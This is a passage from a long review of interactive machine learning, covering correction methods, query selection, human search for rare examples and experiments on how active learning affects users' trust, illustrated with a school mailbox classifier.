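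The test set had only 257 photographs, so a difference of one percentage point is two or three photographs and the ranking is uncertain. Corrections to photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently mostly worked better than corrections to uncertain ones. Using five altered copies of each uncertain photograph even raised the background share to 82%.

A deeper limitation of highlighting is that some wrong reasons have no location in the image. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, worked with microscope images of ovarian follicles, which biologists sort into types by their layers of cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do well by judging size, which a person cannot cross out on a heatmap.

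Their program alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, then shows it to a teacher, who says whether the feature that matters has changed. If it hasn't, the program adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. In the mailbox, if changing "Monday" to "Thursday" stopped the classifier from labelling a message as a complaint, the program would show the new message to the secretary, who would only have to say that it is still a complaint.

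Accuracy on the follicles, averaged over groups with and without the misleading feature, rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for a recent gradient-penalty method. Bender and colleagues' method came first on four of their five datasets and second on the other. The teacher in these tests was another model, usually trained on data without the misleading pattern. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but only on a simple artificial task with grey squares. On the same task, a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the content of the answers rather than the extra images.

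### Learning from an improved output

In coactive learning, the correction is an improved output, such as a ranking of messages in which a secretary has moved an urgent one from ninth place to second. The program has to learn from the difference between this ranking and its own.

Shivaswamy and Joachims describe each possible output y for a situation x by a list of features, φ(x, y). They assume that its usefulness to the user is a weighted sum of these features, U = w*·φ(x, y), where the program doesn't know the weights w*. In each round, the program shows the output that scores highest under its own weights w. The user returns a better version ȳ, and the program updates its weights:

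new w = w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

A word's feature in the ranking might add up the word's occurrences, counting each one in the nth message as 1/n. If only the promoted message mentions a leak, moving it from ninth to second raises the feature for "leak" from 1/9 to 1/2, so the word's weight goes up by about 0.39. Any other word that appears only in that message gains the same amount, even if it has nothing to do with urgency, because the secretary has shown which ranking is better without saying why.

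The theory bounds the program's regret, which is the usefulness of the best possible output minus that of the output it showed. Averaged over T rounds, with weights that start at zero, the regret is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) · Σ ξ

Here R is the greatest length that φ can have, and α is the share of the available improvement that the user's answers capture. The slack ξ is the amount by which an answer falls short of that share. The proof has three steps:

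1. The program's weights grow slowly. It showed y because y scored highest under w, so the update never points further along w, and it adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w. After T rounds, the length is at most 2R√T.
2. Each update increases w*·w by exactly U(ȳ) − U(y), the improvement the user made. Since w*·w can't exceed the product of the two lengths, all the user's improvements together come to at most 2R‖w*‖√T.
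3. Apart from slack, each improvement is at least α times that round's regret. Dividing the total by α and then by T gives the bound.

Small improvements are enough, but answers that capture a tenth of the possible improvement make the bound ten times as large as perfect answers would. Without slack, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

If the slack in the user's answers averages 0.02 and α is 0.1, the guarantee allows a regret of 0.2 however long the program runs. The bound also requires that the user's preferences stay the same and that the program's features can express them. If the secretary moves a message up because the head teacher has just phoned about it, nothing in the message's text explains the change. Sporring points out that an arbitrary correction may not meet the theory's assumptions.

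### Corrections that don't carry over

People usually judge a feature from the few examples in front of them. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) used experiments with people and simulations to study what happens when users choose which features a sentiment classifier may use. On average, these choices did not improve the classifier, and they could make it overfit and do worse on new texts.

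This could happen in the school office. The secretary notices three ordinary messages about the museum trip in the complaints folder and removes the word "trip" from the classifier. Those three messages move to the right folder, but if most other messages about trips are complaints, the classifier has lost a useful word. CAIPI's counterexamples are less drastic than deleting a word, because other labels can outweigh them, but they also rely on a person judging from the few examples they have seen.

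Other corrections never reach the model. If the secretary drags a misfiled message to another folder and the program doesn't store the new label, it will misfile the next similar message too. Sporring's October 2026 review distinguishes three effects of correcting a program's outline of an object in an image. With Segment Anything, a widely used outlining model, a user's clicks can improve the current outline without changing the model. BIFSeg changes its network's parameters, but only for the current image. RootPainter, a program for outlining objects such as plant roots, collects corrections to train a model for later images.

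Even a correction that reaches the model can make it worse. Sporring derives an expression for the average improvement in prediction, measured by log loss:

improvement = information in the correction about future labels − increase in the learner's excess error

Excess error is how much worse the learner predicts than an ideal learner with the same records. An informative correction can still make predictions worse if the update adds too much excess error. For example, if a correction provides 0.3 bits of information about future labels but a poor refit adds 0.4 bits of excess error, predictions get worse by 0.1 bits on average.

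Good results on the current image don't guarantee good results on later ones. In a study that Sporring reviews, five people outlined miniature lab-grown organs with two tools, averaging 0.7 seconds per object with each. During annotation, the adapted Segment Anything tool was slightly less accurate than Cellpose (0.72 against 0.76), but on new test images it was more accurate (0.51 against 0.42).

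Some evidence suggests that corrections can save work on later cases. A physician outlined 933 hearts in CT scans with a version of RootPainter that kept training on the physician's corrections. The last ten took 122 seconds each on average, compared with 421 seconds by hand. But the early cases were slower, and the physician was also gaining experience while the model trained.

The closest test of whether correcting errors teaches a model more than ordinary labelling found no statistically significant difference. Two of RootPainter's developers trained models on three sets of plant images, spending equal time on correcting the program's errors and on labelling images densely. They compared measurements from each model's outlines with reference measurements on new images. The average R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.80 after corrections and 0.75 after dense labelling, with standard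 errors of 0.04 and 0.07. Corrections always came first, so the order may have influenced the result. Six runs for each method are too few to establish that corrections are better, or that the two methods are equally good.

To find out whether its corrections had helped, the school office would need labels that weren't used in training. Sporring suggests drawing a representative sample and comparing the probabilities that the old and new models give to the true labels. If a message is a complaint, and the old model gave that label a probability of 0.60 while the new model gives it 0.75, the gain on that message is log₂(0.75/0.60), or about 0.32 bits. The average gain over the sample estimates how much the corrections improved the model's predictions, including on messages the secretary never saw during training.

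## How does a correction change what the learner asks next, and who should choose?

The program refits the model after every answer, so a correction can change its next question as well as its current predictions. An example with a very small pool shows how this happens and which mistakes the program is slow to ask about.

### How striking out a feature reorders the questions

Suppose the mailbox program reduces each message to two numbers. The first measures tone, from pleased (negative) to annoyed (positive). The second measures timing, from late in the week (negative) to early in the week (positive). A message is a complaint exactly when its tone score is above zero, so timing is irrelevant. But most of the complaints labelled so far arrived on Mondays, and the model gives both numbers a weight of 1.

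The program first asks about message a, an annoyed note sent late in the week, which scores (0.9, −0.8). Its total is only 0.1, so it lies closest to the boundary. The model correctly predicts "complaint". The secretary confirms the label and strikes out timing as irrelevant.

Three messages remain in the pool. The table gives their distances from the boundary under three sets of weights.

| Message | Scores | Correct label | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 0.25) | Weights (1, 0) |
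|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0.2, 0.9) | Complaint | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| c | (−0.3, 1.0) | Other | 0.49, misclassified | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| d | (−0.4, 2.0) | Other | 1.13, misclassified | 0.10, misclassified | 0.4 |

With the label alone, the weights might stay at (1, 1), because the prediction was already right. Closest-to-margin would then select c as the next question. If the correction removes timing completely, the weights become (1, 0) and the next question is about b instead. The program also classifies c and d correctly, although the secretary has seen neither.

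Suppose instead that the correction only partly works, lowering the weight on timing to 0.25. The model still gets d wrong, but d moves from the back of the queue to second place, behind c.

In this pool, the correction saves only one question. Without it, the program would ask about c, and the secretary would answer "other". After such a mistake, the perceptron, one of the simplest training rules, subtracts the message's scores from the weights. The weights would become (1.3, 0), which also remove the effect of timing and classify d correctly.

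The correction matters more if c is not in the pool. The program would then ask about b, and the answer would confirm the model's prediction. With the weights unchanged, d would stay misclassified until it was the only message left.

### Query rules that use the corrections themselves

In Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, the step that selects a query receives only the current model and the pool, with no record of what the secretary has struck out. Corrections therefore affect the next question only by changing the model, with the small exception that CAIPI removes any counterexample that happens to be in the pool. If a counterexample doesn't change the model's weights, the secretary's correction doesn't change the ranking of the remaining messages.

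A query rule could use corrections directly, for example by selecting the message in which the struck-out feature contributes most to the total. With weights of (1, 0.25), timing contributes about 0.23 to b's total, 0.25 to c's and 0.5 to d's. This rule would pick d, the one message the model still gets wrong, and so would test whether the correction had worked. But it could find only mistakes whose cause the secretary had already noticed.

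The program could also ask about a feature instead of an example. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish label queries, demonstration queries and feature queries. A feature query to the secretary might be, "Does it matter which day a message arrives?" The answer would apply to every message in the pool, but it would depend on the secretary's general view of complaints. Wu, Weld and Heer's experiments suggest caution about relying on such views, since people's choices of features did not improve their classifier on average.

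### Mistakes the model is sure of

Before the correction, message d had a total of 1.6, which the standard logistic curve converts to an 83% probability of being a complaint. Classifying d as a complaint was therefore a confident mistake. Researchers often call such mistakes "unknown unknowns".

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost point out in *Beat the Machine* that uncertainty sampling, closest-to-margin and query by committee all select examples the model is uncertain about, and so avoid its confident mistakes. Random checks can be far too slow at finding these mistakes. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a classifier is right about 95% of the pages of each kind. Someone would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

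Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for the classifier's mistakes. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk to submit URLs of web pages that would fool a classifier, and had other people judge whether each page did. Players earned a cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each mistake they found.

The first designs did not work well. Players waited minutes or hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were succeeding. When the system showed the classifier's answer immediately, players mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then split the task in two, with one group looking only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed. They also made the bonus rise with the classifier's confidence in its wrong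 answer.

They compared the final version with a standard check, in which people inspect equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence scores. For hate speech, the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the mistakes the players found were pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence.

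These percentages overstate the gain in efficiency. Players could see the classifier's answers on many pages and submit only the promising ones, and the comparison doesn't count the time this took. The severity of the mistakes players found is stronger evidence, because the standard check mostly found near misses.

The players' finds also shared patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on them, and it did well on finds it had not seen, which would be unlikely if the finds were all isolated oddities. It did poorly on the mistakes found by the standard check, so the two methods had found different weaknesses. But the experiment did not test whether adding the players' finds to the training data would improve the original classifier. Attenberg and colleagues warn that training on too many extreme mistakes can do serious harm.

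*Beat the Machine* leaves players to guess where the classifier is weak. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a starting point. It approximates the model's confident predictions with readable rules, then shows workers a rule and challenges them to find exceptions. If the rule were "messages sent on Monday morning are complaints", the secretary could probably think of an exception immediately.

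### Showing the person the whole model

Explaining queries doesn't reveal confident mistakes either, because the program explains only the messages it asks about. In the polite complaints example, the secretary would have seen a long run of correct predictions with sensible reasons and none of the misfiled messages. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this narrative bias, the gap between how well a model seems to do on its queries and how well it really does.

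They propose explanatory guided learning, in which the person chooses the examples and the program provides a summary of the whole model:

1. Fit the classifier to the labelled examples.
2. Train a small decision tree to imitate the classifier, and write the tree out as rules.
3. Show the person each rule with the examples it covers.
4. Ask for one or more examples that a rule gets wrong, add them to the labelled set and start again.

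In a set of hepatitis records, one rule predicted death for patients between the ages of 39 and 48 whose level of a liver enzyme was above a certain value. A doctor could judge that rule without reading any patient's file. People who find rules hard to judge can instead scan the examples each rule covers.

The summary for the program that missed the polite complaints would include the rule "fewer than seven negative words means 'other'", followed by the 550 messages it covers. Since 100 of these are polite complaints, a secretary reading them in random order would find one after five or six messages on average.

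Popordanoska and colleagues stress that showing these rules alongside an ordinary active learner's queries would not have the same effect. The secretary might notice the bad rule, but the program would still choose the questions and could keep avoiding the polite complaints.

This approach extends guided learning, an earlier method in which people search for examples of a class. The main difference, according to *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020), is that searchers in guided learning get a description of the class but no information about what the model has learned. They may therefore keep supplying examples that the model already handles.

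Some theoretical results support showing people the model. A teacher who knows nothing about a learner's current beliefs can't reliably do better than picking examples at random. A teacher who can see every prediction needs only a modest multiple of the smallest possible set of examples. The guarantee is weaker for a teacher who sees only a summary, because they can correct only the differences between the summary of the learner's classifier and a summary of the ideal one. Popordanoska and colleagues show that the remaining error can be as large as 2ρ, where ρ is the largest error introduced by summarising any of the possible classifiers. If summaries misrepresent up to 3% of messages, the learner could still misfile 6% when the teacher has nothing left to correct.

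Popordanoska and colleagues tested the method with a simulated user, who looked for the least accurate rule and returned a random mistake from the examples that rule covered. One artificial dataset had 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. After 140 questions, uncertainty sampling had concentrated on the clusters it had already found and missed others entirely. In the main experiment, explanatory guided learning had an average F1 score of 0.70 over 100 questions, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty sampling and 0.47 for guided learning.

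Results on real data were less impressive. Explanatory guided learning had the best or joint-best average F1 on eight of 15 datasets. Popordanoska and colleagues then altered each dataset to produce confident mistakes, reversing the labels in ten small clusters and weighting errors there 25 times as heavily. This should have favoured their method, but it came first or tied on only seven of the 15. On one altered dataset, banknotes, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.83 for uncertainty sampling.

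They also report much lower narrative bias, measured as F1 on the queries minus F1 on test data, but this is largely a product of the design. The simulated user looked for mistakes, so the model's F1 on the chosen examples was often zero. On more than half of the datasets, the reported bias is therefore the model's test F1 with a minus sign. A large negative value means the examples make the model look much worse than it is. Such examples protect an office from using a bad program too soon, but they don't give the secretary an accurate view of a good one. The rules might correct that impression, but no real people read them in these experiments.

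F1 stayed about the same when simulated users were less attentive, picking the worst rule 50–80% of the time instead of about 90%. Still, reading up to 30 rules after every answer would take far longer than labelling a message. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge this and think the extra time is justified where overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences.

### Searching for rare classes

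The case for letting people choose is strongest when one class is rare. In Dasgupta's example, where one block among 100 is positive, a person could identify that block immediately by supplying a single positive point.

Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, studied how to choose training examples for an advertising company that wanted to keep brands off objectionable web pages. They compared uncertainty sampling, a query-by-committee method designed for rare classes, random labelling and guided learning on six sets of texts. The common class was 20 to 200 times as large as the rare one. Guided learning supplied equal numbers of examples from both classes, without selecting them for how informative they were. It generally improved the classifier much faster than the other methods.

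They then varied the imbalance on one of the datasets from 5:1 to 10,000:1. At 10,000:1, neither random labelling nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find any rare examples in 10,000 attempts.

They also tracked individual examples of the rare class in a set of newsgroup posts. Uncertainty sampling improved the classifier quickly at first and then stalled for a long time. During the stall, the model confidently assigned groups of rare posts to the common class, and the program reached them only after exhausting the more doubtful posts. Message d in the mailbox example shows the same problem on a much smaller scale.

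Searching normally costs more than labelling. On the newsgroup posts, the two methods gave about equal value for money when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In the company's experience, crowd workers could find several hundred rare pages for about twice the cost of labelling the same number. In an office, searching could sometimes take less effort than labelling, since typing "refund" into the search box may be easier than deciding whether an ambiguous message counts as a complaint.

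Attenberg and Provost simulated the search in these experiments by drawing random examples from each class, whereas a real searcher finds what comes to mind first. The secretary would think of "refund" long before thinking of a polite complaint that never uses the word. Attenberg and Provost note that this bias could hurt or help the learner, because the first examples people find might also be unusually clear.

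In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification* (Levonian, Lee and colleagues, 2022), five data scientists suggested search terms for four tasks on Amazon customer reviews, such as "IMDB" and "Oscar" for finding reviews of films and television. A simulated user started with no labelled reviews and labelled 200, ten at a time. In the versions with search, the user searched only until it had found two positive examples. The table gives the average F1 over 100 runs.

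| Task | Share of positives | Random | Random with search | Uncertainty | Uncertainty with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | 78% | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.888 |
| Five-star review | 62% | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Book | 25% | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Film or television | 6% | 0.258 | 0.344 | 0.667 | 0.717 |

Search made little difference unless positive reviews were rare. Even then, uncertainty sampling without search did much better than random labelling with search. When the user kept searching while fewer than a quarter of the labelled reviews were positive, the score for random labelling rose to about 0.60, still below uncertainty sampling alone.

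This seems to conflict with Attenberg and Provost's results, and rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because one of their datasets had an imbalance of only 20:1. The newer study used features from a pretrained language model, which may make it easier to generalise from the first few positives. It also measured success differently. For an office with a modest imbalance and a current text model, Levonian and colleagues' result is probably the better guide. Such an office would use search to find the first few complaints, then switch to the query rule.

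The simulated search in the older study does not seem to have overstated how much searching helps. Levonian and colleagues also tried an ideal search that always returned equal numbers of positives and negatives. On the film and television task, it helped random labelling slightly less than the data scientists' search terms did.

Levonian and colleagues also measured how far non-random selection distorts the program's estimate of its own F1, which it calculated from the labels it had collected. After 200 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, the estimate was more than 0.1 too low on three of the tasks. On the film and television task it was too high throughout, which could lead an office to stop early. The bias shrank when the program picked two of every ten reviews at random and estimated F1 from those alone, but the estimates then varied more.

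### Picking examples from a map

People can also choose without searching for anything in particular. In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues showed 16 people a map that placed similar handwritten digits close together. Each unlabelled digit appeared only as a cross, so participants chose which digits to label by their position. When they clicked on a cross, the system revealed the digit and filled in the correct label.

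With two kinds of digit, the average accuracy after 20 labels was 0.96 for the participants' choices and 0.85 for 16 active learning methods. With all ten digits, it was 0.42 for the participants and 0.35 for the methods. The participants probably did better because they could see the clusters and choose examples from each, while the methods began with no labels. In a longer simulation, the methods did worse than random labelling until about 50 labels.

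Neither side chose especially well. A program that tried every remaining digit and always took the one that improved accuracy most reached 0.70 on the ten-digit task.

The result reversed when Bernard and colleagues gave participants five minutes to label as many of the ten kinds of digit as they could. Participants produced more accurate classifiers when they answered a query rule's questions than when they picked digits from the map. They could also circle a whole cluster on the map and label it at once, which gave about 450 labels in five minutes, far more than any other method, but the accuracy was still lower. Many participants spent so long tidying up large groups of the same digit that they never labeled some of the others.

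The participants all had experience in data analysis or visualisation. Some of their strategies resembled query rules, such as picking points on the border between two clusters. A school secretary might choose differently, and the emails in a mailbox may not form such neat clusters.

### Can people learn to choose better?

Most people have little reason to know which examples a model needs. In an article from Georgia Tech, Maya Cakmak said people are not so good at teaching robots because they don't understand how robots learn. One remedy is to explain what makes an example informative and let people use that to choose examples themselves.

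Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether explanations written by language models could teach people to choose good questions. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing which point to test. As with the version space, the best test is the one that comes closest to halving the remaining possibilities.

One group learned from examples alone, another also read explanations written by language models, and a third read short explanations by experts. Each participant then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The halving strategy works for all three kinds of problem. Participants' scores depended on how much information their chosen tests would provide.

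The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone, although language models had rated them above simple explanation templates from earlier research. The experts' explanations helped only participants who had started with higher scores. Ai and colleagues call the results exploratory and suspect that the machine-written explanations were too complex for the task. Newer models might write better ones. The trial also concerned choosing tests for faults, and the best choice is usually harder to recognise when choosing examples for a classifier. A few paragraphs of advice may therefore not be enough to teach an office's secretary to choose good queries.

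### Taking turns

The person and the program can change how they divide the work as training proceeds. Attenberg and Provost tried a method that starts with guided search and switches to uncertainty sampling when the gain in accuracy per unit of cost slows. On the newsgroup posts, with search costing eight times as much as labelling, the combination reached high accuracy at much lower cost than either method alone. The search found different kinds of rare post, and uncertainty sampling then refined the boundary around them.

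Popordanoska and colleagues also suggest switching in the other direction. The program would normally ask the questions, but would show its rules regularly, whenever the person requested them, or when its own questions stopped changing the model. They left this to future research. The last trigger seems useful for the polite complaints, since the program could detect that repeated answers were leaving its threshold at seven. It might also go off when the model was finished, and the secretary would then read the rules and find nothing wrong.

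Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested different ways for people and a robot called Simon to take turns, with 24 participants. Participants taught Simon concepts by placing one coloured paper shape above another. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. The shapes could be arranged in 552 ways. Participants could tell Simon whether an arrangement was a house, or test Simon by asking whether it was one.

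Each participant taught Simon in four ways. In the first, Simon never asked anything. In the second, it asked for a particular arrangement after every label. In the third, it asked only when the last label had taught it nothing or when more than 80% of the arrangements had become uninformative. In the fourth, it asked only when the participant said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 participants taught it exactly the right concept. It learned significantly more accurately in all three versions with questions, and Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference between those three. However, every participant began with the version without questions, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Each version also used a different concept, and some participants found certain concepts easier than others.

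Since all three worked about equally well, the choice between them depends largely on what people want. Participants felt least in control when Simon asked after every label. One said this made teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think", but others disliked the constant questions. When they had to choose between the two versions with occasional questions, two-thirds preferred to decide when Simon could ask. The rest preferred to leave the timing to Simon because it took less effort.

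Simon's questions also affected when people stopped teaching. Participants overestimated how much Simon had learned when it asked no questions, which could lead them to stop too early. When it did ask, they underestimated its learning and often kept teaching after it had learned the concept perfectly, so the questions did not save a significant amount of time. Simon might have saved some by indicating when it had nothing more to learn.

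Participants answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked every time, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer more readily when it asked less often. This was partly because Simon could request a change to only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for an uninformative arrangement before it could get to an informative one. Such requests were more common in the versions with fewer questions. In the version where Simon decided when to ask, most of the requests that participants declined were uninformative, and some participants had checked this by testing Simon on the arrangement first. Participants who had directed the early teaching may also have been reluctant to abandon their own plan. A program that lets the secretary lead at first may therefore need to show why its later questions are worth answering.

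## Does being asked, and having to correct errors, raise or lower trust?

People who taught the robot Simon underestimated how much it had learned when it asked them questions. The questions may have lowered their opinion by showing them what Simon was unsure of and by giving them extra work. An active learner that displays its predictions does both, because it picks examples on which its predictions are poor and has a person correct them. Experiments that vary the choice of examples and the work of correcting separately suggest that the choice of examples clearly affects trust. The evidence on the work of correcting is weaker and more mixed.

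### Seeing only the hard cases

Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (*In Automation We Trust*, 2020) studied the choice of examples with 605 crowd workers and a simulated classifier that told similar-looking dog breeds apart. To build the classifier, they asked other workers to identify dogs in pictures of varying coarseness. The share of workers who got a picture right set both the classifier's confidence on that picture and its probability of giving the correct label.

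Each participant then completed a mock training round, keeping or changing the label the classifier proposed for each of 25 pictures. A progress bar ran for about ten seconds to suggest that the classifier was learning from the answers, but it learned nothing. In the test that followed, participants accepted or changed its labels for 25 new pictures and rated their confidence in the classifier.

Five query rules determined which training pictures participants saw. The table shows how they treated the classifier afterwards, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

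| Training pictures | Labels changed in the test | Trust during the test | Trust after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |
| Low confidence first, then high | 18% | 5.62 | 4.46 |
| Random | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| High confidence first, then low | 17% | 5.51 | 4.55 |
| High confidence only | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |

Every group's test used the same mix of easy and hard pictures, labelled by the same unchanging classifier, so the differences between the groups must come from the training pictures. Trust can therefore change without any change in the classifier's quality. Participants who had seen only low-confidence pictures also rated the system as more deceptive than those who had seen only high-confidence ones. The query rule did not significantly affect how much people felt they had collaborated with the system.

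The fairest comparison for an office is between the first and third rows, because nobody would train a classifier by asking only about examples it already gets right. Compared with random pictures, low-confidence pictures lowered trust during the test by 0.45 points and raised the share of changed labels from 17% to 22%. The bias also works in the other direction, since people who saw the unusually easy, high-confidence pictures trusted the same classifier more.

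These figures may understate the effect of real uncertainty sampling. The study chose its low-confidence pictures at random from all those with confidence below 79%, whereas uncertainty sampling would select those near 50%.

Showing people how sure the classifier was did not solve the problem. Participants saw one of seven displays during training, ranging from the label alone to bar charts and maps of the pictures. Among those who trained on low-confidence pictures, people later changed 20% of labels if they had seen only the label, 22% if they had also seen a percentage, and 25% if they had seen a single bar. Iuzzolino and colleagues concluded that the display mattered much less than the query rule. *Assessing User Trust in Active Learning Systems* (Thomas, Oh and Szafir, 2024) also studied these two factors.

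Iuzzolino and colleagues also suggest that the first pictures people see may anchor their opinion, but their averages give little support to this. People who started with high-confidence pictures trusted the classifier slightly less during the test, and slightly more after it, than people who ended with those pictures.

### Was the lower trust a mistake?

Lower trust is a problem only if people trust the classifier less than its accuracy warrants. The average confidence for the three pairs of breeds was 82%, 71% and 81%, or about 78% overall, so the classifier must have mislabelled roughly 22% of the test pictures. The low-confidence group changed about the same share of labels. The high-confidence group changed only 11%, so even if all its changes were right, it left about half of the wrong labels uncorrected.

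This is a rough estimate, and people who change the right number of labels may still change the wrong ones. Many of the pictures were hard for people too. Even so, the group with the least trust may have been the best calibrated, so the experiment doesn't show that uncertainty sampling made people trust the classifier less than they should.

People are more likely to trust a real learner too little than too much, because its queries usually make it look worse than it is. Suppose the mailbox program files 95% of all messages correctly but only 60% of the ones it asks about. After answering 200 queries, the secretary has seen 80 mistakes, while 200 random messages would have contained about ten. A secretary who judges the program by its queries will underestimate it, as Levonian and colleagues' automatic estimates mostly did.

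The office could tell the secretary that the program asks about its hardest cases, but the secretary still wouldn't know how well it does on the rest. It would be more useful to mix some random messages into the queue, mark them as random and count the mistakes among them separately.

### The work of correcting

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 crowd workers reviewed 90 pictures from a program that supposedly drew boxes around human faces. No query rule chose the pictures. Honeycutt and colleagues had drawn the boxes by hand and planted errors in 18 of the pictures. Some errors were missed faces and others were boxes around things that weren't faces.

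All participants judged whether the program had marked each picture correctly. Half also had to fix its errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. They were told that the program would learn from their corrections, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds for a fake update.

After each of the three rounds, participants estimated how accurate the program had been. At the end, they rated three statements about their trust in it, such as "The system performs reliably." Those who had corrected errors estimated lower accuracy and reported less trust. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. Whether people had corrected errors accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy estimates.

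Honeycutt and colleagues had instead expected that correcting a program would raise trust if the program then improved and lower it if it didn't. They based this on studies of human teams, in which people trust a leader more if the leader considers their suggestions, and less if the leader asks for suggestions and ignores them. To test the idea, they gave some participants a program whose accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds, others one whose accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, and the rest one that stayed at 80%. Each program made 18 errors in total.

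The analogy failed, as correcting errors lowered trust whichever program people had, and the experiment found no significant effect of rising or falling accuracy on trust. Yet participants had noticed the changes. Those with the improving program said it had got better, and those who corrected it were more inclined to agree that it used their input correctly than those whose program stayed at 80%. A well-calibrated user would have trusted the improving program more, because a program that ends at 90% accuracy deserves more trust than one that ends at 70%.

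However, the people who corrected errors in the experiment were also the only ones who believed the program was learning from them. Their lower trust might have come from disappointed hopes rather than from correcting errors.

### The same task with the two causes separated

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tried to separate these causes. Their first experiment used the same face task with 107 participants in four groups. Participants either fixed the boxes or only marked pictures as right or wrong, and they believed either that the program was learning from their answers or that the answers went to researchers. The program's accuracy was always 80%.

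People's beliefs about learning had no significant effect on any measure, so disappointed expectations are probably not the explanation. The effect of correcting was also less clear than before. People who fixed boxes were more likely to say the program had gotten worse than people who only marked errors, but the difference was barely statistically significant. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but that difference fell just short of significance, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

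This is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, giving feedback in a task with objectively correct answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but that was the 2020 result. In 2020, correcting the program had no significant effect on how people thought it had changed, whereas in 2026 that was the only measure significantly affected. The new experiment also isn't an independent check, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups.

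The experiment had only 107 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Together, the two papers make it plausible that having to fix obvious errors slightly lowers people's opinion of a program, but they don't establish that it reliably lowers trust.

### A program that seemed to improve

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper tested whether the type of task matters. Participants read short passages from textbooks, which a classifier had sorted into history and computer science. The classifier highlighted the five words that had counted most towards each decision. To give people something to correct, Honeycutt and colleagues trained it on only the first 70% of each book and tampered with three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence of history. Over three rounds of 15 passages, the classifier was right 80% of the time.

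One group gave the program no feedback. A second corrected the program's choice of subject, and a third also edited its list of important words. The last two groups believed the program was learning from them, but it never was. The first text experiment had 144 crowd workers, and the second had 94 computing students.

Neither experiment found a significant effect of feedback on trust or estimated accuracy. In both, though, all three groups thought the program was getting more accurate. The face task had produced the opposite illusion, with every group rating the program lower in the third round than in the first.

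Expecting the system to learn can't explain the apparent improvement, because participants who gave no feedback saw it too, and nobody had told them to expect any change. In the first text experiment, everyone read the passages in the same order, so an easier set in the last round might have caused it. In the second, Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order of the three rounds so that each set appeared equally often in each position, and the apparent improvement was considerably smaller but still present. The order of the passages may therefore have contributed to it, although the participants were also different.

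Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually adjusted their own idea of a relevant word to match the program's. This fits the students' ratings, which show that they found the highlighted words more relevant by the third round. In the school office, a secretary who sees highlighted words with every message might likewise start to think the program is improving after only getting used to its highlighting.

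### Do corrected errors stick in the memory?

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the 2020 result by suggesting that correcting errors makes them stand out more in memory. Participants could approve a correct picture at once but had to redraw boxes on a wrong one. If people judge accuracy by what they remember, those 18 pictures will have a disproportionate effect on their estimates.

Some independent evidence suggests that errors affect trust more than successes do. Iuzzolino and colleagues cite an experiment by Jessie Yang and others in which a wrong recommendation lowered people's trust by more than a right one raised it. People also judged a system more harshly if they could do the task well themselves. Almost anyone can find a face in a photograph, so a program that mistakes a tree for a face looks incompetent.

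The researchers didn't measure what participants in the face experiments remembered. Honeycutt and colleagues mention that people may also have found the extra work a nuisance, and an annoyed participant might give the same low ratings as one who remembers the errors vividly. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to have people redraw every box, including the correct ones, which would be even more annoying but would no longer single out the errors.

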